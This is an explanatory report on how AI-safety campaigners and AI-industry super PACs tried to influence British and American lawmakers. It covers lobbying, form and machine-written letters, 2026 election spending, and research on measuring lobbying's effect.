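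In Britain, ControlAI asks lawmakers to sign a statement that superintelligence would endanger national and global security and that the most powerful AI systems need binding rules. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them in the Westminster parliament and the rest in devolved legislatures. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, but these directly produced only about five to ten of the signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Most of the others followed private briefings by about three staff, so the signatures came mainly from inside lobbying.

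lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They disclosed this and let ControlAI comment on their draft. They compared it with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest. The comparison depends on whom one counts. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so it had recruited roughly 46 members of the Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and an established issue, however, while few lawmakers had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

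Politicians also risk little by signing a general statement. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. More than 70 lawmakers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

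Supporters can also have different aims. According to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's parliamentary campaign, wants Britain both to recognise superintelligence as a threat and to invest heavily in its own AI. A lawmaker attracted by the call for investment might not support strict limits on British developers.

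In the United States, ControlAI's staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices by spring 2026. Encode, a group founded by students, was an official co-sponsor of California's SB 53. In that state, a co-sponsor is an organisation that backs a bill and helps its author pass it. PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, organises street protests and letters. In August 2025, its British branch published a letter in which 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise on safety testing.

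Parents' groups have a different kind of credibility because many of their members describe harm to their own children. More than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul in December 2025 asking her to sign RAISE without changes, but she insisted on changes. By March 2026, parents' groups, teachers' and actors' unions and Christian organisations had joined ControlAI and PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The range of signatories may reassure lawmakers in both parties, though an organisation's endorsement does not show how many of its members would call a lawmaker's office.

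Some campaigns are small. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* had 645 signers, and the narrower letter for the Sanders-Casar bill had 271. If the larger letter's signers were spread evenly across the states, each senator would have heard from about 13 people.

Events can matter more than any of this organising. A bipartisan group of senators began working on an AI safety bill in September 2026 largely because the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, according to sources quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI was also lobbying for federal rules at the time. The larger Resistbot letter, written on 10 September, opens by expressing horror at warnings from Anthropic's researchers. When the news came, campaigners already had a bill and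 a way to contact senators ready.

### Manufactured support

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million. In a 2021 report, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million were fake.

Large broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign to show public support for repeal. Its organisers hired firms that collect people's details online by offering prizes and gift cards. The firms were supposed to ask people whether they wanted to send a comment, but most made up the consent and attached real names and addresses to comments those people had never seen. The campaign produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC and about half a million fake letters to Congress. James found no evidence that the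 broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, but said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under made-up names. The FCC repealed the rules that December. Its majority had wanted to do so from the start, so the fake comments probably did not decide the result. But they made it harder to find out what the public thought, and they gave companies apparent public support to cite.

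The campaign against RAISE in 2025 was less clear-cut. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, according to Transformer. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and mobilising them through petitions, social media and community outreach.

Its advertising cost little per view. Google showed nearly $60,000 worth of advertisements against RAISE more than 6 million times, or about a cent a view. Facebook showed another set about 2 million times for between $57,000 and almost $70,000. One New Yorker may have seen the same advertisement many times, so these figures don't show how many people the advertisements reached. The group also sent text messages in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Gounardes joked to the San Francisco Public Press that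 they warned the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

The Public Press calls the "champion responsible AI" effort astroturf and attributes it to Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also funds. The contract that Transformer found belonged to the American Innovators Network. Anyone who sent that group's form letter was presumably a real person, so the campaign was much less deceptive than the FCC comments. But a New Yorker who received a message about local jobs from a group with that name could easily have failed to realise that Californian investors were behind it.

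Legislators received 79 letters about RAISE, of which 73 supported it. The letters are weak evidence about the advertisements, which began in June 2025 as the bill was leaving the legislature and were aimed at Governor Hochul. She later obtained weaker terms, but opponents were also meeting her office and donating to her campaign, so nobody can isolate the effect of the texts and advertisements.

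### Letters written by machines

Form letters were losing value before language models could write well. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) describes how technology has made large volumes of messages cheap to produce, which weakens volume as a sign that voters care. Language models weaken personal letters as a sign in the same way, because a campaign can now give every supporter a different letter, with a local detail and a plausible story, for little more than the cost of sending everyone the same one.

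In 2019 Max Weiss, a student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal, and people he tested could not tell them from comments written by humans. He then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, then a leading model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the machine-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were almost the same. A reply shows that the office spent time on the letter, but not that the legislator took it seriously or changed a vote. Models have improved so much since then that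 the gap has little bearing on what they can write today.

Professional lobbyists can use the same tools. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had an early model judge whether bills were relevant to particular companies and write letters to the bills' sponsors. Its relevance judgments were right 75.1% of the time, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering no. Its first letter for a drug company supported a bill to negotiate drug prices but didn't ask for changes that suited the company. It did better once Nay told it to seek profitable amendments and present them as serving broader aims. Nay also noted that automated drafting could help citizens and nonprofits who cannot afford lobbyists.

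More recent work looks at how governments should handle the extra mail. Noveck recommended that Congress use AI to sort and understand what people send. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* (2026) argues that well-designed systems can treat a surge of messages as useful input, and cites public consultations in Taiwan, Japan and Kentucky. Such software can find a new argument among thousands of letters, whoever wrote them, but an office can't use it to tell how many constituents hold a view unless it also checks that each sender is real and agreed to the message.

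Offices can also rely more on contact that is hard to fake. Neblo (2025) drew on a survey of 1,001 adults and nineteen years of experiments with deliberative town halls, in which constituents discuss an issue with their member of Congress. Survey respondents were sceptical of institutions but willing to try new forms of contact that seemed authentic and likely to have consequences. A shift towards meetings would make machine-written mail less useful but would also favour people with free time and groups that can pay for travel.

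## Election spending as pressure on lawmakers

Interest groups use letters and meetings to give lawmakers reasons to vote a certain way, and they can also threaten lawmakers' jobs by spending on elections. The AI industry's biggest election spenders are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

### How spending in a few races reaches everyone else

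An AI group can put pressure on many members of Congress even though it can't afford to fight them all. Suppose a group has $100 million and a serious attack on one member costs $10 million (both figures are invented), so it can attack ten members. If only five members sponsor a bill it dislikes, each can expect an attack, but if 100 do, each faces a one-in-ten chance. A member thinking of sponsoring the bill has to guess how many colleagues will join, and if most of them are nervous, few will. The group may then get its way without spending much of the money.

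Lawmakers consider how likely an interest group is to campaign against them, *p*, and how much that would damage their chances of re-election, *d*. The expected harm from antagonising the group is *p* × *d*. An expensive campaign against one early opponent raises other lawmakers' estimates of *p*. If the opponent loses, their estimates of *d* rise too, whether or not the campaign caused the defeat.

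Groups also spend small sums on allies who are certain to win. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising may earn some gratitude from the candidate, and it adds a victory to the group's record. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade association Chamber of Progress, said such strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

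The advertisements rarely need to mention AI, because they only have to make voters like or dislike the candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, a committee that supports Republicans, spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Its sister committee for Democrats praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found both among more than 300 online campaigns.

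### Fairshake and the crypto model

The AI committees copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 it spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, with advertisements that avoided mentioning crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Its most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, Fairshake claimed credit, and Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

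Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. Fairshake also claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races, but many of those winners were never in danger of losing. Likewise, 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning.

### Who pays for the AI committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have given it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. The donation figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.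 The network shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to the same source.

The network spends on Democrats through a committee called Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. In October 2026 it added a third committee, Building the Future, to help candidates who favour data centres. According to White's tracker, the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. More than a third of the spending went to two races, and the other 48 received an average of about $500,000 each.

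Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of that money may be held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that need not name its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

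Meta has its own committees, which concentrate on state politics. The two largest are the American Technology Excellence Project, with $45 million, and a California committee, with $20 million. Two smaller ones work in Texas and Illinois. By June 2026, the four had reported spending only $1.9 million in total, and the two largest were dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Meta and Google also jointly back a committee for California's legislative races, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported.

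Public First was formed in response to Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption without adequate federal rules. Former congressman Brad Carson runs its committee supporting Democrats, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former congressman Chris Stewart runs its committee supporting Republicans, Defending Our Values. Their parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and is its only publicly known large donor.

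Anthropic does not let the nonprofit spend its gifts on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic gave the first $20 million on the condition that it not be used to "influence federal elections". Anthropic gave again in July, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the same restriction on its giving.

By the end of September, the nonprofit had nonetheless passed about $15.4 million to its Democratic committee and $7.9 million to its Republican one, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that $23.3 million came from other donors, whom it does not have to name. The condition may also make little difference, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff and issue advertising, leaving more of the other donors'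 money for elections.

When Anthropic's employees give to the committees directly, their names appear in public filings. They had given about $3.2 million by late June, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, became Leading the Future's main target. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler as the House member for part of Manhattan. Think Big, which belongs to Leading the Future's network, spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of the network's spending on candidates.

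Public First's Democratic committee spent even more in favour of Bores. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, 42% of what they spent on all the primaries. Rogelberg's figure of $27 million also covers other committees, including You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* divides that total into $19.2 million for Bores and $8.2 million against. Citation Needed put Public First's share of the support at $13.2 million in October, while Transformer put it at $15 million in December. The higher figure would bring the two networks' total to about $23 million.

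Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Like Bores, Lasher supported the RAISE Act, which he had co-sponsored. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

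Bores's allies argue that the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for the safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

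The attacks clearly made Bores better known and let him present himself as the candidate the industry feared. But little-known candidates often rise in the polls as a primary approaches, and committees supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as those opposing him. The rise in his support could have come from the supportive advertisements, his own campaign or the backlash against the attacks. Calvin also has a stake in how the rise is explained, because other legislators will be less afraid to sponsor safety bills if they think attacks backfire.

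Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was therefore a confusing warning to legislators in other states. They would have seen that writing a frontier AI bill could bring $8 million of attacks, but also $19 million of support, as well as national attention.

### What happened in November

After the New York primary, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. The largest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network spent $4.8 million on the race, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), out of $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle.

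Committees can hide results like this in an overall success rate. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) divided the races by how predictable they were, using late-October ratings from the Cook Political Report, a forecasting service. Her tracker counts races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive. In seats rated "likely" or "solid" for one party, a committee that backed the favourite could expect to back the winner.

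Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a likely or clear favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, for a total of 84 wins in 92 races, which differs slightly from its own count. If each of the 74 favourites had a 95% chance of winning before Fairshake spent anything, about 70 of them could be expected to win without its money. Its record in the competitive races is much less impressive, since a coin tossed 18 times would land heads ten or more times about 41% of the time.

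Most of the competitive races were primaries. In November, Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general-election races it entered. One was in Ohio, where Brown won his bid to return to the Senate even though crypto committees spent $64 million to stop him, more than the industry had ever spent on one race. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

The AI committees' races can be split the same way. White says that they too won wherever their candidate was always going to win. The table shows the competitive races in which they spent money, with results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It omits four contests, with either kind of money, that were still too close to call when White published.

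| Race | AI money, in millions of dollars | Winner | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | 4.1 from Leading the Future for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | 1.0 from Alliance for a Better Future for Rogers (R) | El-Sayed (D) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | 0.96 from Public First for Marques (R), in the primary | Figures (D) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | 0.81 from Alliance for a Better Future for Collins (R) | Jackson (D) | Lost |
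| Iowa Senate | 0.17 from Alliance for a Better Future for Hinson (R) | Turek (D) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | 0.08, at least partly from Alliance for a Better Future, for Marshall (R) | Hamilton (D) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | 0.51 from Leading the Future for Buckhout (R), in the primary; 0.61 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Davis (D) | Split |
| Nebraska Senate | 0.26 from Public First for Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts (R) | Won |
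| Colorado 8th | 0.60 from Public First against Evans (R); 0.98 from You Can Push Back for Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel (D) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation. The AI committees were on the winning side in two of the nine races, on the losing side in six, and on both sides in one. About $7.6 million of the $10.1 million went to losing candidates. Leading the Future was on the losing side in both of its races, while Public First was on the winning side in two of its three.

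The AI group won ten of 18 races and one of four general-election races, and the second figure is the fairer comparison with Fairshake. Several of the group's contributions, such as $81,000 to a Senate race, were also too small to have made much difference.

### Five per cent or three-quarters?

White wrote that nearly three-quarters of the crypto and AI committees' money went to competitive races. Sledge, writing in The Intercept five days before the election, found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Both can be right. White's figure includes crypto committees, which put about $78 million into the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races, almost as much as AI committees spent on everything. Sledge's figure covers only AI committees and excludes contested primaries, where most of the AI money went.

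As a rough check, the $10.1 million in the table is about 13% of the $79 million that AI committees spent. Excluding the roughly $2.7 million that went on primaries lowers the share to 9%. Some of the South Carolina money also went on a primary runoff, and excluding that would lower the share further. Leading the Future was still spending in the last week of the campaign, which Sledge's count did not cover. Its spending on general-election races rose from $7.4 million on 26 October to about $10 million by the end of the campaign.

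Stan, citing the magazine *Wired*, says that most of this $10 million went to safe seats. Most of the seats that received money may have been safe, but South Carolina could account for nearly half of the money, depending on how much of the $4.8 million the network spent in the runoff.

### Whether the money changed results

The November results give little sign that AI money won close races, but they don't show that it had no effect. Democrats did well across the country and won all eight races in the table that had either a Democratic winner or a Democrat running against the committees' Republican. Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future supported Republicans in the listed races, so they would probably have done badly whatever their views on AI.

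Other wealthy donors lost too. Gioino (2026) reported in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. These defeats make it harder to blame the committees' losses on AI in particular.

A second explanation is that the money itself put voters off. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One of the newer advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina for having the support of an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and its count includes many advertisements about data centres and the cost of living. The count shows that Democrats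 thought the message would work, but it doesn't show whether it did. When the firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue.

Money may matter more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and know less about the candidates. About $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto committees spent on competitive primaries and runoffs went to winners. The AI committees have a weaker record. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). In New York, the candidate with more AI money lost.

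Win rates don't measure how many votes the spending changed. A committee might spend most when its candidate is in trouble, and a candidate who loses by two points might have lost by four without help. White's method exposes inflated success rates, but it doesn't measure this effect either. Her ratings date from late October, so any spending that had already turned a close race into a safe one would count as money for a likely winner.

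### Whether fear changed votes on bills

A committee that wins no close races could still influence Congress if members fear it. The best evidence comes from crypto, where Congress passed a law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) after Fairshake's 2024 campaign. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents this as the kind of return AI donors hope for.

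But the law also had Trump's support, and some members would have voted for it anyway. The crypto industry then failed to win enough support in the Senate for its biggest legislative priority, despite record spending on the midterms, according to The American Prospect. That failure suggests that fear of Fairshake alone was not enough to carry the first bill.

The evidence on AI election spending is mostly about what the spenders intended. White, who is critical of both industries, argues that such committees get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear, but this does not show that any lawmaker changed a vote. The behaviour of some candidates suggests that the spending did not intimidate them. Lasher kept his support for regulation after watching the campaign against Bores. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White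 House, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won a seat in the state senate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These examples are of people who defied the industry in public. Fear of its election spending would mostly show up in decisions that involve no recorded vote, such as not sponsoring a bill or quietly asking for a weaker clause in committee, and legislators have no reason to explain those decisions.

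The threat also continues after the election, because Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Members of the new Congress, who are planning to take up AI legislation, know that the group still has this money, but also that its spending did not sway voters in South Carolina.

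## How researchers measure lobbying's effect

It is hard to tell whether lobbying changed a bill, because nobody can see the version that would have passed without it. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, and the two largest studies of lobbying in Congress found weaker effects than most people would expect.

### One dropped clause, three explanations

Imagine a state bill that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer asks the sponsor to remove the requirement, and a month later she does. Any of these could be the reason:

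- The developer's lobbyist shows her that only two firms could do the audits and that both already work for developers. She had not known this and changes her mind.
- She never expected to keep the clause. She put it in to have something to give away, and trades it to the committee chair for a hearing.
- The governor's budget office says the state can't afford to supervise the audits. The lobbyist hears that the clause is doomed, asks for its removal anyway and tells the client that the meeting went well.

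A developer's lobbyist may ask a legislator to delete part of a bill, and she may then delete it. The developer changed the bill only if the lobbyist changed her mind, but the public record contains the same request and deletion whether or not that happened.

Lobbyists have good reason to choose bills they expect to win on, since they have limited time and clients like success. Suppose a company lobbies only for bills with a 60% chance of passing, ignores those with a 10% chance, and has no effect on either. The bills it supports will still pass six times as often as the ones it ignores. As with election spending, the bias can also make lobbying look less effective than it is, if a company spends most when it is about to lose.

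Opposing campaigns can also hide each other's influence. If a developer's campaign lowers a bill's chances of passing by 15 percentage points and a safety group's campaign raises them by 15, the lobbying will seem to have had no effect, even though either side would have done worse if it hadn't lobbied.

Most proposed laws fail, so a group that opposes a new law will usually get what it wants even if its lobbying has no effect. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tracked 538 energy proposals in Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. A group that opposed all 538 would have had a 92% success rate without doing any lobbying.

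### What each method can detect

The simplest method is to list what each group asked for and count how much of it the final law contains. A researcher can do this for hundreds of groups, but first has to find out what they wanted. American lobbying reports do not give positions, and groups may misstate their goals in public letters. A company that could accept a 72-hour reporting deadline might ask for 30 days and get 15, which would count as a loss even though it got more time than it needed. The count also can't show whether a group got what it wanted through influence or luck.

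Comparing texts can show that a group's wording ended up in a law, and reporters have used this method to find copied model bills. It is much less useful for deletions, because a deleted clause leaves no borrowed words to match, and it can't detect a request made by phone.

In process tracing, a researcher follows one decision through drafts, emails and interviews, looking for the evidence each possible explanation should have left behind. In the audit example, a budget memo written before the lobbyist's first meeting would be evidence against the developer's influence, while a note from the sponsor repeating the point about the two audit firms would be evidence for it. But lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their part and lawmakers to play it down, and few researchers have time to trace more than a handful of decisions.

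Field experiments deal best with groups' tendency to lobby where they expect to win, because researchers choose at random which lawmakers get the briefing or the phone call. The experiments on donors' access and constituents' calls worked this way. However, no company will leave to chance whether it lobbies the committee chair on its most important bill, so experiments mostly test modest requests to ordinary members.

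Researchers use statistical models to compare spending with results across many bills. To correct for selection, they can look for something that affects how much a group lobbies but has no other connection with the outcome. Kang notes that such things are very hard to find. She instead built a mathematical model of how groups decide what to spend and fitted it to the data, which works only if groups decide that way.

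### Who won on 98 issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues set out to study typical lobbying instead of famous cases. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the busiest a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted the people and groups involved into 214 sides, each with a shared goal, and followed every issue for about four years.

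The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns on 47%. Having more members, more former officials or more allies in powerful positions made little difference either. Across eight comparisons, the side with the advantage got its way on 45% to 56% of issues, and all eight results could be due to chance.

Groups defending existing policy were much more likely to win than groups trying to change it. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. In one failed campaign, nearly 100 groups supported abolishing a 3% tax on phone bills, in place since 1898. Nobody organised against it, and the House passed the bill with only two members opposed. But the Senate ran out of time, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for the change had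 gone.

Until recently, frontier AI had no special rules, so companies that opposed such rules had the advantage of defending existing policy. Once a law passes, its supporters have that advantage over anyone who wants to repeal it.

Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons why money predicted so little. First, rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, so they get the same result. Drug companies and AIDS activists, for example, both sought federal money for medicines. Second, a well-funded campaign tends to attract well-funded opponents. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues.

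An effect of money should be easiest to find in those 19 issues, but the evidence is thin. Policy changed on 5 of the 12 issues where the side seeking change was much richer. The book presents this as a sign that a big advantage may help, but 42% is almost the same as the 41% for all issues. Richer defenders of existing policy did better, winning on 6 of 7 issues, although 7 is too few to rule out luck.

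Resources were more strongly linked to outcomes in a statistical model that also accounted for allies and opponents. After two years, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources raised defenders' estimated chance of full success from 76% to 94%, and challengers' estimated chance of at least some change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the advantage had shrunk for defenders and disappeared for challengers, so money may affect the timing of a decision more than its final outcome.

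The White House's position seemed to matter more than money. Defenders of the status quo had an 88% chance of success after two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. But presidents, like lobbyists, can choose issues they expect to win, which may explain some of the difference.

The study has two limits that bear on any claim that money does not matter. Its lobbying figures count everything each side's members spent, including on other issues. Existing policy also already reflects earlier lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of banks that earned fees on government-guaranteed student loans. The banks had won that arrangement years before and only had to keep it.

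### Small odds and large stakes

A company may care more about whether lobbying pays than about whether it usually works. Kang's energy study suggests that lobbying can pay even if it hardly ever changes the result.

Kang followed individual policies, because a bill can die while part of it becomes law elsewhere. For instance, a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill became law as part of the 2008 rescue of the financial industry. She used software to match sections with similar wording across bills, then combined those that dealt with the same issue and affected companies in the same direction. Over the two years, 559 energy companies and associations spent about $608 million on lobbying. In her model, the biggest spenders form four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables), and each decides how much to spend while expecting the others to respond.

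Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Competing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effects. Even with no competition, a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 percentage points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so a 1.2-point change was worth about $6 million, twice the cost. Kang estimated the average return at 137–152%.

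The estimated return depends heavily on the model. Because companies do not report their spending on each policy, Kang assumed that they keep spending until another dollar of lobbying would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit. That assumption would be wrong for companies that lobby out of habit or to reassure their shareholders. The model also does not include environmental groups as major players.

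Kang's *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* does not measure changes to a bill's content, which Kang calls an important subject for future research. Many AI companies would rather weaken a clause than defeat a whole bill, so the study misses much of what they would count as success.

Lobbying can have a larger effect on a single major bill. Ashwin Rode of EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, and a co-author studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–10. They used a prediction market, where people bet on events, to estimate how the bill would change companies' value, and compared this with each company's lobbying spending. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points and that the average return on lobbying exceeded 400%. Companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than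 those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

That result is consistent with Kang's. Her average covers hundreds of proposals, more than 70% of which never got out of committee, while Waxman-Markey was a serious attempt to remake the energy industry. A major frontier AI bill is probably more like Waxman-Markey than like most of those proposals, but one climate bill is a poor basis for predicting how much lobbying would affect it.

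### Whose preferences policy follows

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) instead measured influence by comparing policy outcomes with what different groups wanted. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

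The preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When Gilens and Page put all three in one model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and news reports called the United States an oligarchy.

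The method's weak point is that the two income groups usually agree. Their support for policies has a correlation of 0.94, which makes their separate influence hard to estimate. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which middle-income people had roughly half the influence of the affluent, and the method still estimated middle-income influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens and Page reject this test and say the simulated data did not match theirs.

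In a simpler count, Bashir also found that middle-income Americans got the outcome they wanted in 47% of the 185 cases where the two groups were on opposite sides. That makes it hard to claim that they generally lose. But it doesn't prove equal influence, because middle-income Americans more often wanted to keep existing policy, which usually survives.

In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by studying only policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this creates Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data vanishes in the combined data. The table below uses invented figures to show how this happens, with equal numbers of both kinds of policy at 50% support.

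| Support among lower-income people | Share passed, if the affluent like the policy more | Share passed, if the affluent like it less | Share passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | no such policies | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | no such policies | 30% | 30% |

In both middle columns, 20 points more support from lower-income people raises the share of policies that pass by 10 points. The overall column stays at 30%, as if their views had no effect. Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data, but he does not claim to have shown that all income groups have equal influence, and he thinks the data can't settle that question.

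The columns also differ from each other, since policies pass more often when the affluent like them more. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that this sounds close to the original conclusion. Enns replied that lawmakers don't have such detailed figures on each group's support, so something else must explain the gap.

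None of this is much evidence about billionaires, because a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers could earn between them. Interest groups' positions, which are more relevant to lobbying, still predicted policy after Gilens and Page accounted for public opinion, though their full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

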